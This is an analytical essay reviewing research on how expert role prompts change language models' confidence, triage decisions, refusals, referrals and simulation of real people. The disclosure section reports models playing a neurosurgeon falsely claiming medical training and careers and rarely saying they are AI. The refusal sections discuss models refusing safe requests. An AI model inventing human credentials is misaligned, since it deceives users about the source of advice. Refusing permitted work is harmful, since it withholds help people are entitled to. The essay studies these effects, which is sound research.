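Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, borrowed their method from research on overconfidence in people. They tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level, taking the expert questions from GPQA. One prompt asked the model to answer ten questions. A separate prompt asked it to estimate how many of the same ten it could get right, without answering any.

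They asked for the answer and the confidence rating in separate prompts because models tend to be overconfident when they give both at once. On 100 short factual questions, GPT-4o's average confidence was 87% when it gave both together, but it got only 31% right. With separate prompts, its expected score was 25% and its actual score was 36%. GPT-4o was not given a role in either case.

To test roles, Xu and colleagues compared the model's estimate for itself with its estimates for an expert, a layman and a randomly chosen person. Their measure is called overplacement:

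overplacement = (confidence in the other person − accuracy in that person's role) − (confidence in itself − accuracy as itself)

Suppose a model predicts it will get 7 out of 10 questions right and gets 6, so it overestimates itself by 1. It predicts an expert would get 9, but when told to answer as an expert it gets 6 again, an overestimate of 3. Its overplacement of experts is the difference between the two overestimates, 3 − 1 = 2 questions out of ten. Because accuracy was the same both times, this equals the difference between the two predictions, 9 − 7.

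All three models rated experts' performance too high relative to others' and laypeople's too low, even though the models' accuracy stayed much the same in every role. Xu and colleagues conclude that expert roles easily inflate a model's confidence.

The wording of their prompts makes me-too agreement with that conclusion difficult.

The accuracy prompt began with "You are a" and the role. The confidence prompt described someone else, "A", as an expert in the subject and asked how many questions A could answer. The model was therefore predicting another person's score, not rating its own answers while playing an expert.

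That prediction could be sensible. GPT-4o got about 41% of the GPQA physics questions right and expected to get 58%. If it had predicted 65% for an expert, the formula would have counted this as overplacement, even though people with doctorates score close to that on the Diamond selection of the same test. The experiment shows that these models expect experts to know more than laypeople, which is reasonable, but not that a model told "You are an expert" becomes surer of its own answers.

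Xu and colleagues did word the confidence question in the second person when they varied race, gender and age instead of expertise. Accuracy again hardly changed, but Llama 3 and Claude 3 predicted lower scores than they achieved for every group, while GPT-4o's predictions differed little between groups. So a role can change stated confidence without changing the answers, at least in some models from early 2024. The details are less certain, because the paper's introduction describes the Asian persona as more confident than the others, while its conclusion lists it among the underconfident ones.

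If a model gives only a single estimate of how many of its ten answers are correct, a reader can't tell which ones to doubt. If an expert role raised that estimate from 7 to 9, every answer would seem more reliable, including the wrong ones.

Newer models' stated confidence can change with the wording of the request, even when no role is assigned. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept the answers of Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash to 99 trivia questions fixed and reworded only the request for confidence. Confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence was less stable when researchers reworded the confidence question than when they reworded the request for an answer. A tester who adds "You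 are a leading cardiologist" and sees confidence rise by five points would need to check that an irrelevant rewording doesn't do the same.

Matching the role to the model's training doesn't eliminate overconfidence either. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), general and specialised models judged whether statements were true. Their average confidence exceeded their accuracy in all four arrangements, including the one that matched roles to training.

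### Sensitivity and threshold

Two of the specialised models in that experiment, one trained for code and one for mathematics, labelled all 20 statements true. Ten of the statements were true, so each model got those right, got the ten false ones wrong, and scored 50%.

Real triage systems show a milder version of this. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy* (Fraser, Crossland and colleagues, 2023) compared several systems with physicians' advice for 37 emergency patients. Ada, a symptom-checking app, matched the physicians in 23 cases, and ChatGPT 3.5 matched them in 22. Despite these similar agreement rates, Ada's errors were mostly too cautious (nine, against five unsafe ones), whereas all 15 of ChatGPT's were unsafe.

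Accuracy depends on both how well a system tells cases apart and where it sets its threshold, and signal detection theory measures the two separately. A triage system, for example, might score how urgent each patient's case looks and send everyone above a threshold to emergency care. Urgent patients tend to score higher than the others, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the groups' average scores, measured in units of their spread. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for the share of urgent cases caught, which is a different quantity.) Lowering the threshold catches more urgent cases but raises more false alarms. The system can catch more without raising more false alarms only by getting better at telling the two groups apart.

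Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of urgent cases the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-urgent cases it flags. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The criterion, c, describes the threshold, and a lower value means the system flags cases more readily.

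Suppose a system catches 70% of urgent cases and raises false alarms on 10% of the others. Its d′ is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.81. After someone changes the prompt, it catches 90% and raises false alarms on 30%. Now d′ is 1.28 − (−0.52), again about 1.81, while c has fallen from 0.38 to −0.38. The system is no better at distinguishing urgent cases from the others, but it now flags cases as urgent on weaker evidence.

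What this does to accuracy depends on who the patients are:

| Share of patients who are urgent | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 72% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 72% | 88% |

The extra hits and false alarms cancel out when there are equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent cases. The change looks like a 16-point gain in skill when nearly all cases are urgent, and a 16-point loss when almost none are.

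A lower threshold can still improve judgement. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 are urgent, the new prompt catches 20 more urgent cases but also raises 180 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing an urgent case is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, and for a stroke it may well be. But a hospital that wants a lower threshold could state it in the prompt without calling the model a doctor.

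Prompts seem to move thresholds more easily than sensitivity. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measured how 13 models separated unsafe requests from safe ones under different system prompts. The average threshold (c) was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and it shifted in the same direction in every model. A model with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.35 would then refuse 81% of unsafe requests instead of 73%, and 7% of safe ones instead of 4%. Changes in d′ were smaller and less consistent. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but the three leading commercial models received only 28 to 30 requests each. The prompts were also safety instructions, not expert roles.

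*Represented but misread* (2026) found much the same with attempts to bias a model's judgements about texts. The threshold moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where it had room to move, and sensitivity changed reliably in three of them.

### Emergency roles in clinical models

In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested expert roles on decisions where a threshold matters most. They used five medical models: four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and MedGemma 27B. The HuatuoGPT models were adapted from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, so they are from the same generation as many of the general models in the accuracy tests.

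The researchers assigned the role in a single sentence of the system prompt, which described the model as an emergency department physician or nurse. For comparison, they used a "helpful assistant" role and a version with no role. Everything else stayed the same. The model read a patient's details and answered with one letter, which stood for staying at home, seeking routine care or seeking emergency care.

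An urban emergency department had seen 1,466 of the patients between 2013 and 2020 for a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. The other 201 were routine cases described by their symptoms.

In the emergency group, the physician and nurse roles raised accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points and lowered the expected calibration error by about as much. In the routine group, the same roles often lowered accuracy, by about 10 points, and made calibration worse. Some smaller models also became less consistent in the routine group. The letter they wrote matched their highest-probability letter about 20 points less often.

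Abdullahi and colleagues write that the two effects cancel out over all cases, leaving modest net improvements. But if every model had gained 20 points in the large group and lost 10 in the small one, the gain over all 1,667 patients would be about 16 points. So either 20 points is near the top of the range of gains across models, or the pooled figure weights the two groups equally.

### Whether a lower threshold explains the results

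In the triage example, accuracy improves among emergency patients and worsens among routine ones with no change in skill. The paper's risk figures fit this too. Medical roles made the models send more patients to emergency care, by up to 21 percentage points in HuatuoGPT-7B. They also raised the ratio of over-triage (sending a low-risk patient to emergency care) to under-triage (failing to send a high-risk one), by up to 0.76 in HuatuoGPT-70B.

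But real skill could also raise both figures. If the system in the example caught 90% of urgent cases instead of 70% while its false alarms stayed at 10%, its d′ would rise from 1.81 to 2.56. It would also send more patients to emergency care, and its ratio of over-triage to under-triage would rise because under-triage had fallen. We would need the hit rate and the false-alarm rate within each group to separate the explanations, and Abdullahi and colleagues report neither. The threshold explanation is therefore an inference, although their description of roles as "behavioral priors" that reshape a model's attitude to risk comes close to it.

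How to interpret the scores depends heavily on the mix of correct answers, which the paper doesn't report. If all 1,466 emergency patients needed emergency care, a program that always printed the letter for that answer would score 100%, and any prompt that pushed a model towards that letter would seem to make it more expert. The source the paper cites for the routine cases doesn't give the mix either, since Fraser and colleagues describe only 40 patients, all in an emergency department.

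The risk figures give a minimum for the share of patients who needed emergency care. In the physician role, HuatuoGPT-72B sent about 68% of patients to emergency care and made roughly one over-triage error for every hundred under-triage errors. Nearly everyone it sent must therefore have needed to go, so at least two-thirds of the patients did. The true share may be much higher in the larger group, because those patients had arrived at an emergency department with a suspected stroke.

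The size of the gain supports the same conclusion. A lower threshold can add at most one correct answer for each extra patient it sends to emergency care. HuatuoGPT-7B's emergency referrals rose by 21 points. If its accuracy also rose by about 20 points, the great majority of its extra referrals were right. The model would have to distinguish who needed emergency care to achieve that in a mixed group of patients, but it could do so just by referring more patients if almost everyone needed emergency care.

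The threshold explanation fits the routine cases less well. If HuatuoGPT-72B's error ratio covers both groups, the model over-triaged fewer than ten patients, which could have lowered its score on the 201 routine cases by at most five points. Any larger loss must have come from other errors, such as sending people to a doctor when they could have stayed at home. That would also reflect a lower threshold, but a different one, since choosing among three lettered options involves two thresholds.

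Abdullahi and colleagues argue that consistent gains under both medical roles show an influence on how the models decide, beyond surface style. In HuatuoGPT-72B, consistency between the answer letter the model wrote and the most probable one rose by about 4 points, which is good evidence that the role changed more than the final wording. It doesn't show better discrimination, though, because a moved threshold would change the underlying probabilities too.

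The calibration gain could come entirely from the accuracy gain, so it may not be further evidence that the model has a better grasp of the cases. Suppose a model is 90% confident on average and right 60% of the time, a gap of 30 points. If a lower threshold for calling a case an emergency makes it right 80% of the time in a group full of emergencies, and its confidence doesn't change, the gap shrinks to 10 points, even though the model is no better at identifying which of its answers to doubt. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) makes the general point that expected calibration error mixes a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones with its tendency to be confident.

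Another plausible explanation, between skill and bias, is that the role gave the model information about the patient. "You are an emergency department physician" implies that the patient is in an emergency department, where people are more likely to need emergency care. That implication was true and useful for the stroke patients but misleading for the routine cases. A good doctor would use the same information, so the gain would be legitimate, but it would come from learning where the patient was, not from being told to act as an expert. *Represented but misread* suggests that models can also adjust too much for such information. When told how common each answer was, instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2 shifted their judgements too far, while the versions without instruction tuning shifted too little.

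The obvious test is to write "This patient has come to an emergency department" without assigning a role and measure how much of the gain remains. Testing a primary care physician role would also be informative, which Abdullahi and colleagues acknowledge they didn't do. If that role restored accuracy on the routine cases by making the models less likely to raise the alarm, the same explanation would apply to both groups.

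Even a measured change in d′ could come from a shift in threshold alone. The usual formula assumes that scores are equally spread out in both groups, but *LLMs as Signal Detectors* found that this was false for every model it tested. On a graph of z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate), equal spreads give a line with a slope of 1, but the models' slopes were as low as 0.52. With a slope of 0.6, if a system's false alarms rose from 10% to 30%, its hits would rise from 70% to only about 84%. Its calculated d′ would fall from 1.81 to 1.50, although only the threshold had changed. Testers can avoid this problem by measuring each role at several thresholds.

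The benefit of shifting a model's threshold for acting may also not carry over to another model. Dong and colleagues shifted the thresholds of several open models by training them to imitate copies of themselves that had been nudged towards acting. Sensitivity didn't change significantly, but accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too ready. Of two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, one started out too reluctant and the other too ready. A role that makes models readier to act could therefore improve one release's accuracy and reduce the next one's.

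### Bold and cautious doctors

If a role works by moving a threshold, adding an adjective to the role should give some control over that threshold. Abdullahi and colleagues tested this by making the emergency physician "bold" or "cautious", with inconsistent results. In HuatuoGPT-72B, HuatuoGPT-7B and MedGemma, both adjectives increased the share of patients sent to emergency care by up to 4 percentage points. The cautious version sent more patients than the bold one in HuatuoGPT-72B (72% against 69%) but fewer in MedGemma (85% against 87%).

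The ratio of over-triage to under-triage did not vary consistently with the role either. The cautious role raised it from 0.01 to 0.14 in HuatuoGPT-72B, but in MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-8B the bold role gave the higher ratio.

Part of the trouble may be that "cautious" is ambiguous. A cautious doctor might send a patient to hospital just in case, or might hesitate to declare an emergency without more evidence. The direct instructions that Gupta and Tanwisuth used were less ambiguous and moved the threshold in the same direction in all 13 models. Someone who wants fewer missed strokes would probably do better to tell the model that directly than to ask for a cautious physician.

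Cautious wording is easier to produce than sound judgement. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* found that expert roles made language more careful and recommendations longer and more structured, and linked the apparent gain in expertise more to style than to facts. A reply can include every sensible caveat and still recommend sending a stroke patient home.

### What AI judges and clinicians preferred

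Abdullahi and colleagues also gave the models 466 patient questions designed to draw out unsafe advice. The questions had no answer key, so three AI judges ranked the replies. They ranked the medical roles above the plain model for safety, helpfulness and factual accuracy. They also often ranked the cautious physician as safer than the bold one, even though the cautious role hadn't reliably made triage decisions more cautious.

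The judges were GPT-5, HuatuoGPT-70B and HuatuoGPT-72B, and the last two were ranking their own answers. On individual cases, the judges agreed little more often than chance would predict (Cohen's κ was between 0 and 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement). The preference for medical roles appeared only in the averages.

Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, then compared pairs of replies without knowing which had come from a medical role. On the safety questions, they preferred the medical role in 77.5% of the judgements they made with at least 50% confidence, and in 83% of those made with at least 70%. Their agreement was moderate (average κ of 0.43). On the reasoning behind triage decisions, they preferred the medical role in only 59.2% of the judgements made with at least 50% confidence, and they had low confidence in 95.9% of their responses.

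Abdullahi and colleagues take this as support for the AI judges, but the way they chose the pairs makes that doubtful. For each task they picked 25 cases in which all three judges had favoured a medical role and 25 in which all three had favoured a non-medical one. Clinicians who always agreed with the judges would have chosen the medical role in half the pairs. The 77.5% figure means that the clinicians either often overruled the judges in favour of the medical role or felt sure mainly about the pairs where the judges had favoured it too.

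The clinicians' preference is still the best evidence that the medical roles improved the safety advice, since experienced doctors can spot dangerous advice that a layperson would miss. But it comes from a small, selected sample, and the judges' rankings were less favourable in some categories. On questions that invited the model to practise medicine without a licence, they ranked HuatuoGPT-70B higher for both safety and helpfulness when it had no role than when it played an emergency physician. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that a professional role can make the model overconfident, and that it may then put acting like a doctor ahead of the safeguards it would otherwise follow.

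## What an expert role does to refusals and admissions of ignorance

A model playing a doctor can hold back in at least four ways. It can refuse to help with something harmful, abstain because it doesn't know the answer, refer the user to a human professional, or disclose that it is a machine. A good expert would do each for a different reason, but all four kinds of reply can open with "I'm sorry, but", and researchers often count several of them as one.

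| Act | Example with a cardiologist role | When a good expert would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A user asks how to make a poisoning look like a heart attack, and the model declines. | When helping would probably cause serious harm, however well the expert knows the answer |
| Abstention | A user asks how narrow his arteries are, and the model replies that nobody could tell without a scan. | When the knowledge or evidence is missing |
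| Referral | A user says his chest tightens on the stairs, and the model tells him to see a doctor this week. | When the person needs an examination or treatment that the expert cannot give |
| Disclosure | A user asks where the model trained, and it says that it is an AI and has never treated a patient. | When the listener might otherwise mistake the source of the advice (a medical student should also say "I'm not a doctor yet") |

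Language models often recommend seeing a professional without saying that they are not doctors. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted these two acts separately in replies to mental health questions. When the request was for an app to help with anorexia, 98.6% of 369 replies recommended consulting a professional, but only 6.2% said that the model was not a doctor.

Cruder counts of refusals hide such differences. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) counted any reply that began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", "as an AI" or "I cannot" as a refusal, so its count includes abstentions and disclosures. Gupta and Tanwisuth had an AI judge sort replies into six kinds of behaviour, but a human rater agreed with its labels on only 72 of 105 replies.

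Refusals and admissions of ignorance may also be related inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals with abstentions on 213 sets of closely matched prompts and found that both depend largely on the same pattern of internal activity, with some differences specific to each. A prompt that makes a model refuse more might therefore also make it say "I don't know" more often, even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

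### Refusing harmful requests

Hu and colleagues tested 12 roles, including a "safety monitor", a specialist in spotting dangerous requests. On JailbreakBench, a set of 79 prompts that attempt to get around a model's safety training, this role raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%, or by 14 prompts. The bare title, "You are a safety monitor", produced about half of that rise. The longest version of the role raised refusals more than the bare title did, but it also told the model to keep "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", an instruction to refuse that would make sense without any job title.

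The starting figure of 53.2% matches Qwen's rate with an empty system prompt. The gain is a little smaller when measured from the developer's default prompt, which is the starting point in this table. The figures after the arrows are for the matching expert, which should be the safety monitor for these tests.

| Model | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% → 66.8% | 55.7% → 69.6% | 63.2% → 65.6% |
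| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.5% → 79.0% | 19.0% → 29.1% | 73.2% → 77.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.5% → 96.0% | 68.4% → 68.4% | 93.6% → 97.8% |
| R1-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

The two reasoning models refused almost nothing in any role. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the models' later training on DeepSeek-R1's output, which contained no safety examples. They argue that this training erased the refusals the original models had learned. If so, a role cannot restore refusals that training has removed. But the study may have missed some refusals, because the researchers cut off every reply after 256 tokens, when a reasoning model may still be considering the request, and by default had each model judge whether its own replies were refusals.

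Assigned roles can also weaken refusals.

Even where the refusal rate rose, the increase doesn't show better judgement, because a program that answered "I can't help with that" to everything would score 100% on all three tests. Hu and colleagues didn't test any harmless requests, so we don't know how often the safety monitor would have refused them.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) tested both safe and unsafe requests, using a safety-minded system prompt instead of an expert role. With this prompt, Qwen3.5-27B refused 157 of 200 unsafe requests, up from 118, and 60 of 250 safe ones, up from 33. By the signal detection formulas, the threshold (c) fell from 0.44 to −0.04, while sensitivity (d′) rose only from 1.34 to 1.50, a difference that could easily be chance. This trade-off may suit a service that attracts dangerous requests but not a pharmacy's help page.

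More explicit instructions don't reliably help a model tell the two kinds of request apart either. Gupta and Tanwisuth compared vague prompts, prompts that stated when to act, and prompts that also gave a default for uncertain cases. The average threshold fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, so models refused more readily at each step, but sensitivity hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). A longer job description for the safety monitor could likewise raise refusals without improving its ability to tell the requests apart.

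### Declining for lack of knowledge

A role could make early chat models claim they were unable to answer questions they could answer. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) assigned 19 social identities to ChatGPT-3.5 and tested it on 24 sets of questions, including mathematics, law and medicine. When asked directly, the model answered that disability doesn't affect mathematical ability. But when told to answer as a physically disabled person, it declined mathematics questions on the grounds of disability. It scored on average 33% lower in this role than as an able-bodied person, and abstentions made up 58% of its errors. As a religious person, it declined a physics question, citing a focus on faith and morality.

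One of the prompts told the model to mirror the "knowledge and abilities" of the person, so the researchers had partly asked it to hold back. But they didn't say what the person knew, and the model relied on a stereotype instead.

Telling the model not to refuse, or not to stereotype, made little difference. Changing the persona from a physically disabled person to "a physically disabled historian" for history questions shrank the gap significantly, while a general instruction to assume expertise in the subject helped less. The expert role improved the model's decisions about when to answer, but mainly by counteracting a problem that the rest of the prompt had caused.

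Professions don't have a consistent effect on how often models refuse. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that models declined at different rates when playing similar people, and that different models favoured different professions. The problem has since shrunk in some model families. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues gave 16 open-weight models harmless classification tasks and 15 social identities to adopt. When the task was to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B declined 87% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B only 0.1%. They conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of the identity and that the choice of model and task matters more. Gemma 2 9B is an exception, since it declined 13% of the time with an identity and almost never without one.

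Researchers who build fictional and historical characters have the opposite problem, because their characters know too much. *Character-LLM* (2023) trained models on scenes in which a character was asked about things beyond its time or background and responded with bewilderment. Without such training, a role doesn't reliably predict which questions a model will decline. In *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025), models playing people who had died often answered questions about later events instead of abstaining, and they were also less accurate than with no role.

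*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models fail to detect what a character couldn't know, or detect it and answer anyway. The study used 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. One set of questions asked whether the character knew of something outside its time or world, such as a modern invention. Another set asked for a fact about the same thing, with "I cannot answer that question" among five options.

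| Model | Said the character would not know | Then declined the factual question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% |

The models mostly identified the limit in one set of questions but did not keep to it in the other. The two sets ran in separate conversations, so no model contradicted itself within a single conversation.

Some newer models are much better at withholding facts that their character couldn't know. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote scenes in which the prompt contained a fact that the character could not have picked up, for example because two mechanics had said it in Spanish, which the character didn't speak. Each scene had a second version with a different hidden fact, which let Zhang subtract lucky guesses. Eleven open-weight models revealed the fact at rates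 67 to 72 percentage points above guessing, while GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed within one point of guessing. But Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points after changes to the layout and wording of the prompt, so a good result with one prompt format doesn't guarantee a good result with another.

It isn't clear that a model should respect its character's limits when the user wants expert advice. In these tests, a true answer counts as a failure if the character couldn't have known it. Basil and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash declined science questions outside its assigned field, which fit the role but withheld answers it might have got right. Useful abstention depends on what the model itself knows, and none of these experiments tests whether an expert role improves that kind of abstention.

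A direct instruction can make models admit ignorance more often. *AbstentionBench* (2025) used a system prompt that described when not to answer and told the model to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. Models then declined more of the unanswerable questions, but not significantly more of the answerable ones.

### Sending the user to a human professional

*Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, referred users to doctors, therapists or helplines. The models answered 840 short messages covering 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety, each at four levels of severity, with and without roles copied from ten popular characters on Character.AI, a role-playing site. The roles reduced referrals in every model, and by more than half in most. Referrals fell significantly even for the most severe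 symptoms.

These were fantasy characters, such as the demon-hater, not experts, and a model might reasonably take a message to one of them as part of a story or game. Medical roles can have the opposite effect, as they did in the triage experiments by Abdullahi and colleagues, perhaps because a message to an emergency physician suggests a real patient.

As with refusals, a higher referral rate isn't always better. All eight models sometimes recommended professional help to a user who had written only "My energy levels have not changed much." Benson and colleagues therefore don't treat the rate as a measure of quality.

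### Admitting to being a machine

Even when given no role, models now seldom include a warning about their own limitations. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" as warnings, but not suggestions to see a doctor. The share of answers with a warning fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no warnings.

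The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, which distributed its warnings oddly. They appeared in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a confident mistake can also be dangerous. The decline therefore removed some warnings that did little good. It also left so few warnings in ordinary medical answers that an expert role has almost none to suppress.

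A role matters much more when the user asks where the expertise comes from. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested this on 16 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each conversation had four questions, starting with "How did you acquire your knowledge?" and moving on to the model's reasoning and limitations. The user never asked directly whether the model was an AI. Another model checked each of the 19,200 answers for any acknowledgement that the speaker was an AI, including a description of how it was trained.

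When given no role, or the role of "AI assistant", the models disclosed that they were AI in at least 99.8% of answers. In four professional roles, they did so in an average of 36.2% of answers. The rate was highest for a financial advisor (60.1%) and lowest for a neurosurgeon (24.0%), and on the opening question alone the neurosurgeon's rate was 3.8%. Some models playing the neurosurgeon described their medical school, six-year residency and thousands of operations.

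The prompts encouraged this by including biographies. The neurosurgeon prompt specified 25 years of experience at top medical centres, while the financial advisor prompt mentioned only hundreds of clients, so the gap between them may reflect the biographies rather than the professions. A bare "You are a neurosurgeon" might produce fewer fabrications. Average disclosure rates across the professional roles also ranged from 2.8% to 74.2% between models, and larger models did not reliably disclose more. These results qualify Lu and colleagues' observation that models usually keep identifying themselves as AI while acting as a lawyer or researcher.

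In a separate run with the neurosurgeon, Diep tried three changes to a prompt under which the models disclosed that they were AI in 22.7% of answers. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised disclosure only to 26.2%, and telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4%. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%, although the effect ranged from a fall of 8 points in one model to a rise of almost 90 in another. Most of the models could evidently keep the role and still say that they were AI, but even with this last instruction a third of the answers did not.

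In one of Diep's sample conversations, the model acknowledged uncertainty about the medicine and the limits of its knowledge, but still falsely claimed to have had a career as a surgeon. A reader who checks only for overconfidence would miss that false claim.

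## How closely a model can copy a particular person

Suppose a cardiologist sees the 58-year-old man whose chest tightens on the stairs and wrongly decides that he has strained a muscle. A perfect copy of her would make the same mistake. A less exact copy might match her on everything else but make a better decision here, because it notices that the tightness comes with effort and goes away with rest, and sends him for tests.

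The patient wants a copy of the cardiologist that gives the right answer, even where the cardiologist would get it wrong. A lawyer preparing to cross-examine the cardiologist wants a copy that reproduces the cardiologist's real opinions, including the mistaken ones, and so does anyone trying to find out what cardiologists currently believe. Sometimes the same user could want either. *From Role to Person* (2026) describes agents that represent an absent colleague at work, including "their expertise, their perspective, and their characteristic ways of reasoning". A user might ask such an agent whether the colleague will approve a bridge design, which calls for her real opinion, good or bad, or whether the bridge will stand, which calls for the right answer.

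How often a copy agrees with an expert only loosely limits how accurate the copy is. Suppose the cardiologist gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and a copy gives the same answer as her 90% of the time. Each disagreement either corrects one of her errors or replaces one of her right answers with a wrong one, so the copy could be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time. If the disagreements are random, it is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. Statistical copies of human judges have sometimes been more accurate than the people they copied. But a user who sees only the copy's answer can't tell whether the cardiologist would have disagreed, or which of them would have been right.

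### Finance chiefs with and without their past answers

Economists who study business expectations want a model to copy people faithfully. Every quarter, Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks ask chief financial officers (CFOs) how optimistic they are about the US economy, on a scale from 0 to 100. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 try to reproduce each of 6,075 answers that CFOs of public companies gave between 2002 and 2025.

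The prompt told GPT-5.4 to answer as the finance chief of a specific company on a specific date, using nothing published later. It included a profile with up to 12 details, such as the person's name and job title and the company's revenue, workforce and credit rating. The model could also search the web for material published up to the same date. If the person had answered the survey in the previous three years, the prompt listed up to 12 of those answers and the model's earlier predictions for that person. The individual answers are confidential, so the model couldn't have memorised them in training.

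The model's average score was 56.6, close to the finance chiefs' 60.1. That is weak evidence of copying, because a program that printed 57 every time would do about as well. Graham and colleagues therefore also measured whether the copies differed from one another as much as the real people did:

disagreement ratio = standard deviation of the model's scores / standard deviation of the real scores

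For each quarter, they divided the standard deviation of the copies' scores by that of the real scores. A ratio of 1 means that the copies were as varied as the originals, and 0 means that they all gave the same score. When people were answering for the first time, the model had only their profile and whatever it found on the web, and the ratio averaged 0.26. When the prompt included their earlier answers, it averaged 0.90. If the real scores had a standard deviation of 16 points, the copies' would be about 4 points in the first case and 14 in the second. Iadisernia and Camassa's invented economists would have a ratio of about 0.19 for current-year inflation (0.03 / 0.16), so a real name and job seem to distinguish the copies from one another little better than an invented biography does.

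A high ratio doesn't show that the right copy gave the right score. Shuffling the finance chiefs' real answers among them would give a perfect 1. Graham and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in people's answers the model's scores could explain, and they repeated this for 3,594 answers with parts of the prompt removed:

| What the model had | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Web search | 9.5% |
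| Profile | 9.5% |
| Profile and web search | 9.6% |
| Past answers | 30.8% |
| Past answers and profile | 35.7% |
| Past answers, profile and web search | 37.5% |

With web search but no profile or past answers, the model apparently had the date of the survey but not the identity of the person whose answer it was predicting. It did as well as when it had the person's name, job title and company, so the profile on its own gave it almost no information about the individual. The 9.5% probably reflects how finance chiefs in general felt that quarter. The quarterly averages of the real answers had a standard deviation of 6.7 points, against 17.6 for individual answers, so differences between quarters make up roughly 14% of the variation (6.7² / 17.6²).

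This is the best evidence here for giving a model a record of a particular person rather than just the person's name. But most finance chiefs aren't famous, and a name like Warren Buffett's might help the model more.

It is less clear what the model learned from the record. Some people habitually answer around 50 and others around 80, and the prompt included an instruction to use past answers as a guide to each person's "style, optimism bias, and level". The model could learn these habits without learning anything about how the person thinks about the economy. But it did more than repeat the last answer. Among people who had also taken part in the previous quarter, the model's score helped predict the new answer even after Graham and colleagues controlled for the previous one. A stricter test would compare the model with a weighted average of all the past answers in the prompt, which can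 be calculated without a language model.

The copies were much worse at a task closer to a finance chief's expertise. The model's predictions explained only 7% of the variation in finance chiefs' forecasts of their own companies' revenue growth. Graham and colleagues point out that real finance chiefs know about pending orders, internal costs and the board's plans, none of which a model can get from public information and old survey answers.

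All these figures measure how closely the model matches the person, not how accurately it predicts the economy. Graham and colleagues say this explicitly and note that executives' expectations can be biased. Their check on whether the model was using knowledge of later events shows how much the two measures can differ. For the survey of early 2020, they set the cutoff at 14 February, just before the pandemic shut down much of the world economy. The model was no gloomier than in the preceding quarters, and neither were the human forecasters. GPT-5.4 had surely learned about the pandemic in training, but using that knowledge would have made it match the finance chiefs less closely, even though its economic forecast would have been more accurate.

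### Copies that know too much

The finance chiefs' records were earlier answers to the same question. People who want a copy of an expert usually have a new question, and the results for new questions are much worse.

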